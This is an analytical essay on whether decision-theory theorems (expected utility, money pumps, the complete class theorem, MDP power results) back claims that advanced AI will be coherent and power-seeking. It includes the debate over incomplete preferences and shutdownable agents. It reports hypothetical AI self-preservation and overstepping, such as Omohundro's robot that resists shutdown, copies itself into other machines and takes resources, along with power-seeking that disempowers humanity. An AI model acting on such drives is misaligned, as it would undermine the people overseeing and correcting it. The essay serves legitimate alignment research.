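# Whether formal results support informal arguments about AI agency

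## The informal arguments and what a theorem would need to show

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity rest on the prediction that sufficiently capable systems will behave like agents with consistent goals, and that agents with almost any goal stand to gain by acquiring power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) roughly describes artificial agents as AI systems that have goals in the outside world and act on their beliefs about it to reach those goals.

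These claims began as informal arguments illustrated with everyday examples. Their defenders have since looked to mathematics for support, citing theorems from economics about consistent preferences, proofs about optimal behaviour in a standard model of choice over time, results in decision theory about which means are useful for most goals, and "selection theorems" about the structure an agent must have if it performs well across many tasks. Critics accept the proofs but dispute what follows from them.

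The first step of the informal argument is that capable agents avoid sure losses and therefore act as expected utility maximizers, which means that they score outcomes with one utility function and choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average score. The second step is that maximizers with almost any goal gain from survival, resources and control. The conclusion is that capable agents whose goals are not the ones people intended will seek power at human expense.

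### From avoiding losses to maximizing expected utility

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) that systems able to improve themselves will converge on an architecture derived from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. He claimed they will also show four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro (2008) illustrated the danger with a chess-playing robot. He wrote that, without special precautions, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety.

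Omohundro's reasoning is easiest to follow in a ten-minute talk from March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel, and never end up better off by their own standards. Omohundro called an agent exploitable if it loses resources in this way without any compensating benefit. He took the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and his successors to show that every agent is exploitable unless it behaves as an expected utility maximizer, though critics have since found serious gaps in that step. Economic rivals and natural selection punish only the weaknesses that somebody currently exploits. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI that inspects its own workings would look for all possible weaknesses and repair every one that did not take too many resources to fix.

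Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the same case at greater length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His example is a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a mushroom slice, the diner pays a penny to switch to pineapple, then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom. The diner ends up with the original slice and one penny less. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something it likes less than what it could have had. The diner has followed a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

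Yudkowsky also gives a subtler example than circular preferences. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than she started with. None of these trades is foolish on its own, but together they leave her worse off because they imply different exchange rates between apples and oranges. An agent whose trades all fit one set of exchange rates can express them in a common unit, called utility.

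A preference ranks one option above another. An option may be a sure thing or a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, as Yudkowsky does, that an apple has a utility of 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take one apple and flip a fair coin, then give an orange on heads or three plums on tails. The offer has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, against 1 for keeping the apple, so an agent that maximizes expected utility accepts. It would accept whatever the odds of heads, since either prize beats the apple. If the tails prize were a single plum, the decision would depend on the odds. With probability p of heads, the offer would have an expected utility of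 2p + 0.5(1 − p), which exceeds 1 only when p is greater than one third.

Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, would not change any of these choices. The agent acts as an expected utility maximizer if some utility function and some probabilities fit its choices, whether or not it represents these numbers internally.

According to the coherence argument, capable agents will avoid dominated strategies and will therefore act as expected utility maximizers. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, calls this a surprisingly simple way to make predictions about systems that nobody has built yet. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs an older version with a stronger conclusion, that advanced AI will be "goal-directed", consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Yudkowsky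 conceded that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argued that a machine much more intelligent than people would still look coherent to them because they could not spot its remaining lapses.

An argument for expecting goal-directed AI does not have to involve sure losses. MIRI's *The Problem*, a more recent statement of the danger, argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour, because a system that gives up at the first obstacle will not finish a long task.

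### From almost any goal to survival and resources

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gave the claim about power its standard form. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, began with the orthogonality thesis, which says that intelligence and final goals (the things an agent values for their own sake) can vary independently. A highly intelligent system might therefore care only about counting grains of sand or calculating the decimals of pi. This would seem to make such systems unpredictable, and Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is meant to restore some predictability. It says that attaining any of several instrumental values, things worth having as means, makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. The thesis itself includes the consequence that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent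 agents."

Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources as instrumental goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it survives and keeps that goal. Matter and energy are useful for nearly any project. Even a modest goal may not limit the resources an agent uses. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep spending resources on rechecking the count, so long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

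Bostrom hedged more than many of those who cite him. Agents that cannot expand easily may find that extra resources are not worth the effort of acquiring them, and he said that rivals of similar power complicate the reasoning in poorly understood ways. He also put little weight on exploitation. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that declines to bet, loses little by its incoherence and saves the effort of removing it. Bostrom was writing about beliefs, but the same reply applies to inconsistent preferences, and it bears directly on Omohundro's inference that an exploitable agent will repair its preferences.

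### States, actions and rewards

Phrases like "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" are too vague to prove anything about. Most of the theorems about power make them precise with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time. An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, rules for which state comes next, and a numerical reward for each state.

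Suppose a robot starts at a desk. It can switch itself off permanently or walk to a corridor. From the corridor it can enter a library or a garage, and it then stays there. It gets a reward of 1 per time step while off, 2 in the library, and 0 everywhere else. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "walk to the corridor, then enter the library". A discount rate γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The value of a policy is the sum of its discounted rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest value possible.

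Switching off at once gives a discounted return of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). Going to the library earns nothing at the desk or in the corridor and then 2 per step, for a discounted return of 2γ²/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the returns are 9 for switching off and 16.2 for the library, so going to the library is optimal. At γ = 0.4 they are about 0.67 and 0.53, so switching off is optimal. The returns are equal at γ = 0.5. If the off state and the library swap rewards, switching off is optimal for every γ above zero.

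So whether this robot resists shutdown depends on which states have rewards and how heavily it discounts later rewards. Theorems about power treat the rewards as unknown and count how many of the ways of assigning the same rewards to states make an option beyond the corridor the best one.

The model already restricts what can count as a goal because, as Tarsney points out, it represents an agent as maximizing a discounted sum of rewards assigned to separate moments. The robot's current rewards can't express the goal of visiting the library exactly once, because each step in the library gives a reward of 2 however many steps came before.

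### How strong a claim the argument needs

The last step of the argument, from useful power to human loss, needs two further premises, according to Tarsney. First, developers must find it hard to be confident, before releasing a system, that they have trained the default tendency out of it. He attributes this to the orthogonality thesis together with the difficulty of alignment, which means getting AI systems to want what people want them to want. Second, a superhuman agent that values power as a means must be catastrophically dangerous, whether because it would succeed in taking control, because it would achieve disastrous final goals, or because its best route to power would involve harming people. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves and defends only one of its premises.

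David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes apart the premise about power itself. Bostrom's definition runs together two claims, he argues, and the case for catastrophe needs a third:

- Goal realization: certain things, power among them, would raise the chance of an agent's final goal being achieved, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
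- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad uses money as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He does want his monthly salary, so he pursues money to some degree. This is far from wanting to rule the world, which most people would find unappealing even if they thought they could do it.

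Maximizing expected utility does not close the gap between these claims. Suppose an agent's utility function gives 10 to the stolen money and −50 to the harm the robbery does. Robbing the bank then scores −40, so the agent maximizes expected utility by leaving the bank alone. A proponent can answer, citing the orthogonality thesis, that an AI system's utility function need not include that −50. Bostrom's calculator of pi, for example, would turn against humans as soon as it expected to compute more decimals by doing so. But the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely developers are to produce an agent indifferent to human disempowerment. Thorstad also notes that "misaligned" is a broad term, which would include a system that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much.

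The same premise about power is part of longer arguments. In Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad examines, the premises are that it will become feasible by 2070 to build powerful agentic systems, that there will be strong incentives to do so, and that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The remaining premises are that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans, that the problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence supports the claims about difficulty and power-seeking. If it holds only in the sense of goal realization, both claims lose much of their support.

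### Three questions for every theorem

To judge whether a theorem supports an informal claim about AI agency, we need to ask whether its assumptions hold for real systems, how strong its conclusion is, and what further premise would connect that conclusion to the claim. A small result in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* shows why these questions need separate answers. In its example, Robert, a hospital administrator, has a fixed budget and a list of options, including a $1,000,000 liver transplant that saves one child and $10,000 of nurse training that saves an expected 100 lives. If he saves as many lives as his budget allows, his choices fit some consistent price per life, apart from complications with very large items.

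The result assumes that Robert cares only about the number of lives saved and that he saves as many as possible. Real administrators may do neither. It shows that some price per life fits his choices, not that he has a figure in mind. More than one price may fit. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, with no options in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit equally well. To predict that actual hospitals will behave this way, we would also have to assume that something, perhaps auditors or competition for funds, pushes them towards saving the most lives.

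For AI systems, Omohundro gave that last role to self-improvement. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximization in his own proofs, but he calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption" and doubts that optimization pressure guarantees it. If a theorem is about power, Thorstad's three claims can be used to rank the strength of its conclusion. Bostrom's definition uses the word "implying" to move from what would help an agent to what agents will do, and that step needs a further premise.

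## What the theorems cited for coherence say

Defenders of the coherence argument say that a family of theorems supports examples like the pizza trades. Their lists usually include John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theorem, Leonard Savage's theorem, the Dutch book results, Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem. Yudkowsky compared them to spotlights that all shine on one mathematical structure. The theorems differ considerably in their assumptions, and only some of them concern loss.

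### From axioms to a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Below, pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, where p is strictly between 0 and 1.

- Completeness: for any X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
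- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, whatever Z and p are.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and it prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

Independence means that someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails". Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Someone who likes gaining a penny, but would refuse to risk death for one however small the risk, violates it.

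The axioms let us derive numerical utilities from an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. The axioms guarantee that there is exactly one probability q at which the agent is indifferent between getting the bicycle for sure and getting the car with probability q and otherwise nothing. If q is 0.3, we can give the car a utility of 1, nothing a utility of 0 and the bicycle a utility of 0.3. Now consider a fair coin flip between the car and the bicycle. Independence lets us replace the bicycle with the gamble the agent finds equally good, so the coin flip is as good as a 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 chance of the car. The agent therefore prefers the coin flip to a 60% chance of the car.

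This is a representation theorem, which shows when a set of preferences can be described as maximizing expected utility. It constrains preferences and does not involve loss or exploitation. If an agent violates independence, no utility function describes its preferences in this way, but it does not follow that the agent will lose anything.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as with a fair coin. Savage derived them from the agent's preferences. If an agent prefers a prize that pays out when it rains to the same prize paying out when it stays dry, the agent treats rain as more likely. Savage's axioms ensure that comparisons like this fix a single probability for rain, along with a utility function. A theorem by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey has a similar form, and both results constrain preferences without involving exploitation.

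### Results about beliefs

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent has a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. The agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and collects exactly $1 either way. The Dutch book argument for probabilism is that such bets exist if and only if the agent's credences violate the probability axioms.

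Another Dutch book result is about conditionalization, the rule that on learning E, an agent should adopt the credences it previously had on the supposition that E is true. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance of a storm tonight and an 80% chance that its train will be cancelled if the storm comes, but on learning of the storm, its credence in a cancellation would be only 60%. Today it pays a bookmaker 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the train is cancelled, with a refund if there is no storm. If the storm comes, it sells the ticket back for 60 cents, losing 20 cents. It also takes an even bet that wins 10 cents if there is a storm and loses 10 cents if there isn't. The agent considers each of these bets fair, but it loses 10 cents overall whether or not there is a storm.

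These results do involve exploitation, but they only constrain beliefs. They assume that the agent buys and sells bets at prices that match its credences, and they put no limits on what it wants. An agent could have perfect credences and still have the pizza diner's circular preferences.

Cox's theorem is even further from the coherence argument, because it involves neither preferences nor losses. The physicist Richard Cox showed that if degrees of belief satisfy certain axioms, they have the same structure as probabilities. One natural requirement is that learning A and then B should leave you with the same beliefs as learning B and then A.

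### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, does connect loss to expected utility. It applies to policies, which determine what action to take after each possible observation. One policy strictly dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Suppose that there are finitely many circumstances and options, and that the agent can choose between options at random. Then a policy is not strictly dominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the circumstances.

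For example, suppose there are two possible states of the world, rain and no rain. Option A pays 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, written (10, 0). Option B is (0, 10), and option C is (4, 4). If the probability of rain is p, the expected payoffs are 10p for A, 10(1 − p) for B, and 4 for C. C beats A only if p is below 0.4 and beats B only if p is above 0.6, so C is never the best option, whatever the probability of rain.

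Neither A nor B dominates C, because each gives 0 in one of the states. But an agent that flips a fair coin to choose between A and B gets an average of 5 whether or not it rains, which is better than C in both states. So the coin flip dominates C, and no probability of rain makes C the best choice.

Now suppose that C's payoffs were (6, 6). C would be the best option whenever p was between 0.4 and 0.6, and no mixture of A and B would give at least 6 in both states. The proof of the theorem generalizes this by treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in each state. If nothing dominates a policy, we can draw a line (or a hyperplane, if there are more than two states) between that policy and all the points that would dominate it. The slope of the line gives the probabilities.

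All of this assumes that payoffs have already been reduced to one number per state and that the agent values a coin flip at the average of those numbers. If the payoffs were dollars, C might be a sensible choice. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the dollars it receives. C gives it a utility of 2 in either state, whereas a coin flip between $10 and $0 has an expected utility of about 1.58. The coin flip no longer dominates C, and C is the best option if rain has a probability of 0.5. The theorem's numbers therefore have to be utilities, not dollars. An agent that wants both apples and oranges but has no rate of exchange between them doesn't have such numbers, so its options can't be drawn as points with one coordinate per state.

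### The charge that there are no coherence theorems

Elliott Thornley (2023) argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem on this list provides the result that the coherence argument requires. Thornley defined a coherence theorem as one implying that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey do not concern dominated strategies, and the Dutch book results and Cox's theorem do not concern preferences.

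The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. An agent without such preferences can't be represented as an expected utility maximizer, but the theorem doesn't apply to it and so gives no reason to think the agent will lose anything.

Thornley didn't claim to have invented this sense of the term. He collected quotations from more than a dozen papers and posts that, in his view, asserted that such theorems exist. In one essay, Grace says that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will make strictly worse choices by its own standards in at least some situations. According to a commentary on Yudkowsky's essay, any system either acts like an expected utility maximizer under some probabilistic model or throws resources away. Taken literally, these claims apply to all agents, including those without complete preferences.

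### Omohundro's derivation

Thornley traces the claim to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which tries in an appendix to derive the expected utility theorem "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms." If the derivation worked, it would provide exactly the theorem the coherence argument needs, but Thornley finds two errors in it.

He argues that Omohundro's first error is to ignore completeness. An agent that paid a penny at each of the pizza diner's three trades would lose three pennies each time it completed the cycle. This shows only that an agent that makes such trades will lose money unless its strict preferences are acyclic, meaning that they never form a circle.

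Transitivity is a stronger condition than having no cycles. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C violates transitivity without having a cycle. A commenter on the post showed that some agents like this can still be exploited. Suppose the agent is indifferent between A and C. It starts with C, pays a dollar for B, and pays another dollar for A. Because it is indifferent between A and C, it prefers C plus a dollar to A, so it accepts that trade and ends up with C again, a dollar poorer.

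Thornley accepted that this works against an agent that is exactly indifferent. But an agent might instead have a preferential gap between A and C, a lack of preference that persists after a small improvement to either option. The extra dollar then need not make the agent prefer C to A, so the agent can keep A.

According to Thornley, Omohundro also assumed that any transitive set of preferences ranks all the options in a single order. Consider an agent that prefers one basket of fruit to another only if the first has at least as many apples, at least as many bananas, and more of one of them. These preferences are transitive and never go in a circle, but they don't rank a basket of three apples and one banana against a basket of one apple and three bananas. No utility function represents these preferences, because a utility function would either rank one of these baskets above the other or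 make the agent indifferent between them. If the agent were indifferent, adding an apple to either basket would make the agent prefer that basket, but adding an apple to the second basket leaves the two unranked.

The second error is to ignore continuity. Omohundro described his argument about choices involving chance as a simpler version of one by Green (1987). Thornley points out that Green assumed all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except independence, and claimed to offer "only a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence. Green's argument therefore can't replace all four axioms, because it assumes the other three, including continuity.

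These gaps matter because Omohundro wanted the theorem to predict so much. In a talk on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), he extends his claim about self-improvement to AI systems of every kind, including neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem-provers. Even if we grant that self-improvement removes every such weakness, the penny-cycle argument only shows that the resulting system will have no circular preferences, and the fruit-basket agent already has none.

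The philosopher Johan Gustafsson later published a book (2022) with a more careful money-pump argument for each of the four axioms. Thornley denies that the book repairs the coherence argument. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, and Thornley says the argument for completeness fails against agents that follow a certain policy about options they have previously turned down. Gustafsson was also defending a different conclusion, that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms, whereas the coherence argument predicts that advanced AI systems will satisfy them.

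### The replies

Thornley wrote that theorems can be proved without substantive assumptions, while money-pump arguments depend on assumptions that may be false. In the discussion below *There are no coherence theorems*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that a typical theorem has the form "Suppose X, then Y", and that X is an assumption. He then gave a small theorem about money pumps to show that such theorems exist.

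Shah's agent attaches a price to every switch between possible worlds. The price is positive if the agent would pay to switch and negative if it would have to be paid. Suppose the prices never add up to more than zero over a series of switches that ends where it began. Then if the agent would pay to go from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand at least the total of those two prices to go back to the first. If it would pay 3 cents for the first switch and 2 cents for the second, it must demand at least 5 cents to switch back. Otherwise someone could profit by taking it round the loop.

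Shah pointed out that he had assumed the agent's preferences are complete, since it has a price for every switch, and that its prices don't change over time. Someone who buys lunch at noon and would refuse a second lunch at one o'clock isn't caught in a cycle, but a fixed list of prices can't describe them.

Thornley replied that X is only the antecedent of a conditional, so the theorem is true whether or not X is. He agreed that Shah had proved a theorem, but said it wasn't a coherence theorem in his sense, because it only establishes that preferences have no cycles. The argument over the word "assumption" doesn't seem important, because we can turn any money-pump argument into a theorem by moving its premises into the antecedent. We then have to ask whether real AI systems satisfy the antecedent.

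Shah conceded that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's strict sense, but he found the definition "pretty weird". He added that people who put a theorem into English always leave out some of its conditions, though he thought it fair to criticize someone for leaving out a condition that readers might reject. He advised researchers to argue for, or at least highlight, the assumption that an AI system will have goals or preferences.

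Another reply, usually credited to Yudkowsky, tried to supply the missing theorem. It used the penny cycle to establish transitivity. For completeness, it argued that an agent has no preference between goods it can't compare and so shouldn't object to swapping them, which would let someone swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump. The reply claimed that these two steps, together with the complete class theorem, produce at least one coherence theorem and so refute the post's title.

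Thornley answered that the penny cycle establishes only acyclicity, and that an agent with no preference between two options can still refuse to swap one for the other. An agent that refuses to take anything worse than an option it has already turned down can avoid every money pump for completeness without acting against its preferences. This holds if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. So the attempted counterexample needs the extra premise that advanced agents won't behave in this way.

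The same critic then compared Thornley's agent to a rock. The complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock either, because a rock has no preferences, but the critic thought this was hardly a reason to doubt that the theorem is informative about powerful agents. The critic asked for a system that steers the future effectively, can't be described as an expected utility maximizer, and isn't dominated. Thornley replied that a rock is the wrong comparison, because we can represent it as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. His example was an agent, as powerful as you like, that prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. He said the proof of the complete class theorem breaks down for this agent because, without completeness, no utility function gives a single number for each outcome. Without those numbers,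 we can't treat the agent's policy as a point, so there is no hyperplane from which to read off probabilities.

This shows that the proof doesn't apply, but not what such an agent would do in a realistic situation, which is what the critic had asked for. Another commenter similarly asked for a concrete case of a highly intelligent and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't seem very dumb. This commenter also called the post's title "just straightforwardly wrong", because the theorems are real and relevant to agents that act coherently, even if they don't prove what happens in practice.

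Someone else responded with three ways an AI system might end up with incomplete preferences. Complete preferences might require too much computation, the system might learn to imitate humans whose own preferences are incomplete, or its developers might train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. These cases don't establish that useful AI systems will have incomplete preferences, but they make it hard to dismiss the possibility as a mathematical curiosity. The last case is less clear, because a system that always chooses to do nothing in those situations might just strongly prefer doing nothing.

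### What a prediction about AI systems needs

About a year later, Thornley tried to separate the disagreement about words from the disagreement about AI. Some people use "coherence theorem" for any theorem relevant to whether agents are coherent. He accepted that coherence theorems exist in that sense, but argued that they can't support the coherence argument.

By this point Thornley and Shah agreed about what the complete class theorem establishes: an agent with complete and transitive preferences is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. According to Thornley's summary of their exchange, Shah considered it a benign mistake to leave out the condition that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley thought the mistake was serious, because completeness and transitivity are two of the four axioms that the coherence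 argument is supposed to establish.

Thornley seems right about this, at least when the theorem is used to predict what AI systems will be like. Bales's version of the conclusion, that artificial general intelligence will behave as if maximizing expected utility, requires several premises beyond the theorem. The system must have complete, transitive preferences that are stable enough to describe. It must also have utilities for outcomes within each state, and value gambles with known odds at the average of those utilities. Thornley's short statement of the theorem omits the premise about gambles, though the square-root example shows that the result depends on it. Finally, training or self-improvement must eliminate dominated strategies, even though doing so may take more effort than it saves, as Bostrom noted about incoherent beliefs.

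The theorems may still be useful as evidence. Some commenters thought they strongly suggest, without proving, that advanced agents will be close to expected utility maximizers. One of them argued that Thornley had only swapped one assumption for several others, because to avoid losses, an agent without complete preferences needs advance knowledge of trades, the ability to reason backwards, and a special policy. Thornley accepted this. He also became less confident that it's reasonable to assume that AI systems will know in advance which trades they will be offered. Without that assumption, some money pumps for transitivity work again, so there may be some reason to expect transitive preferences.

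Thornley also agreed that it "could well be right" that if you build the most powerful agent you can, without understanding precisely how it works, you'll probably get something close to an expected utility maximizer. His main target was the prediction that if developers built a powerful agent that doesn't maximize expected utility, the threat of exploitation would probably push it to become a maximizer later. That prediction relies much more heavily on money pumps, because the agent would need a reason to change preferences it already has.

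The distinction matters for safety because Thornley hopes that developers can train agents to have incomplete preferences, and that such agents will let people shut them down. He suspects that researchers overlooked this option because they had accepted the coherence argument. He also warns that, despite his criticism, agents trained in the standard way might still be expected utility maximizers for some other reason, and that an agent that isn't one could still be dangerous.

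## Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited

The coherence argument could work without a theorem if agents with incomplete preferences could not avoid exploitation in practice, because a capable agent would then have a reason to fill in the preferences it lacks. If such an agent can avoid exploitation, the threat gives it no reason to become an expected utility maximizer.

### Gaps and ties

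Thornley illustrates a preferential gap with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose someone prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a bill to one of two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills would make them prefer that pot. But they will probably still have no preference between the album and the egg with the dollar. If so, they have a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

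An agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always chooses something when it has to. If it takes the egg on some days and the album on others, it might be indifferent between them or might have a gap in its preferences. To tell which, we have to see how it chooses when one option is sweetened, and even that test depends on assumptions. Suppose someone is indifferent between the egg and the album, and between the egg plus a dollar and the album, but prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. These preferences are complete but not transitive, so the test would wrongly indicate a gap. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) examines the exact rationality conditions under which such tests do reveal incompleteness.

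### A money pump that permits a loss

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for completeness in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book *Money-Pump Arguments*. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus one dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. It knows in advance which trades it will be offered.

At the first node, the agent has A. It can keep A, which ends the sequence, or swap it for B. It doesn't prefer A to B, so swapping isn't against its preferences. At the second node, it can keep B or swap it for A−. It doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may swap again. Swapping both times is a dominated strategy, because the agent ends up with the egg minus a dollar when it could have kept the egg and the dollar.

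The pizza diner with circular preferences strictly preferred each slice on offer to the one in hand, so those preferences required every trade. The egg owner, however, could avoid the loss by keeping A at the first node or B at the second, and neither choice would go against the owner's preferences. Thornley calls a money pump like this non-forcing.

This defence of the agent is incomplete. If the agent settled each choice with a fair coin, it would have a one in four chance of losing a dollar in each sequence, and a 94% chance of losing at least once over ten sequences. A capable agent would want to avoid this, so it matters whether it can do so while keeping the gap in its preferences.

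### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley answers that the agent can follow the policy mentioned earlier, of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that swapped the egg (A) for the album has turned down A. It prefers A to A−, so the policy rules out A− and the agent keeps the album. It has no preference between the album and A−, so keeping the album is no worse by its own standards.

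Thornley gives a short proof that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent turns down A at the first node and goes on to a choice between B and C. Because it looked ahead, it wouldn't have gone on unless at least one of B and C was no worse than A. To force a choice against the agent's preferences, the policy would have to rule out B for being worse than A, leaving only C, when the agent prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C, so both options are worse than A and the agent wouldn't have gone on. The proof extends to longer sequences.

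The proof relies on transitivity and foresight, and the policy also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. Without foresight, the agent could give up the egg for a closed box and then have to choose between the egg minus one dollar and the egg minus two dollars, both of which the policy would forbid.

Thornley replies that in such a case we can blame the loss on the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences. That answers the charge that incomplete preferences are irrational, but it is less convincing against predictions about AI systems, because training that penalizes losses will penalize them whatever their cause.

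An agent with circular preferences could also avoid losses by sticking to a plan, but the plan would at some point require it to choose something it strictly disprefers. If an agent has preferential gaps, its plan only has to settle choices where it prefers neither option. Gustafsson, who has done much to develop money pumps for completeness, accepts that the two cases differ. He and Francis note in a footnote to *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

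### Two people and one pizza

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write about the theory of agents, argued that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. Wentworth had earlier thought that a system could avoid exploitation by refusing to trade between options it couldn't compare. He changed his mind partly because such systems miss out on possible gains.

In their example, John and David share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. They trade their pizza for another only if neither vetoes the trade. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of those. No utility function can represent the pair's preferences, because it would have to give anchovy the same utility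 as both pepperoni and mushroom, while giving pepperoni a higher utility than mushroom.

Suppose the pair is equally likely to face two situations. In one, they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy. In the other, they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. John vetoes the first exchange and David vetoes the second, so they end up with mushroom or anchovy, each half the time. But before the offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up the veto he would have used. They would then get anchovy or pepperoni, each half the time. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain.

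The contract needs adjusting if the offers aren't equally likely. If pepperoni were three times as likely to be offered as anchovy, the contract would cut David's chance of anchovy from 75% to 25%. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having David give up his veto with a probability of one third. The pair then gets anchovy 75% of the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 25%. Whether or not David gives up his veto, a utility function fits the pair's new preferences. If he keeps it, the function can give anchovy and pepperoni the same utility.

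Wentworth and Lorell think that a single agent with incomplete preferences would have the same incentive, because we can treat it as a committee whose members each have a veto. It could commit itself in advance, or modify itself, to act on more complete preferences. They presented this as an intuitive argument and listed several weaknesses. The argument assumes that both committee members agree about which offers will come, and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but judge each exchange by itself when offers arrive.

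Thornley's reply focused on this last assumption, which he calls the myopic veto rule. An agent can instead compare whole sequences of trades. It rules out a sequence if another available one leads to a result that every committee member likes at least as much and at least one likes more. It then picks any of the remaining sequences. Suppose the pair knew they could get from mushroom to pepperoni only by way of anchovy. They would accept the anchovy to get the pepperoni, without signing a contract.

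According to Thornley, an agent that looks ahead can avoid the loss while keeping its preferential gaps. An agent that doesn't look ahead won't know what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. A designer or a training process could respond to the loss by completing the agent's preferences, as Wentworth and Lorell pointed out, but the coherence argument was supposed to show that agents would make this change themselves. Designers could also choose to leave the gaps in, though Thornley concedes that the usual training methods may make this difficult.

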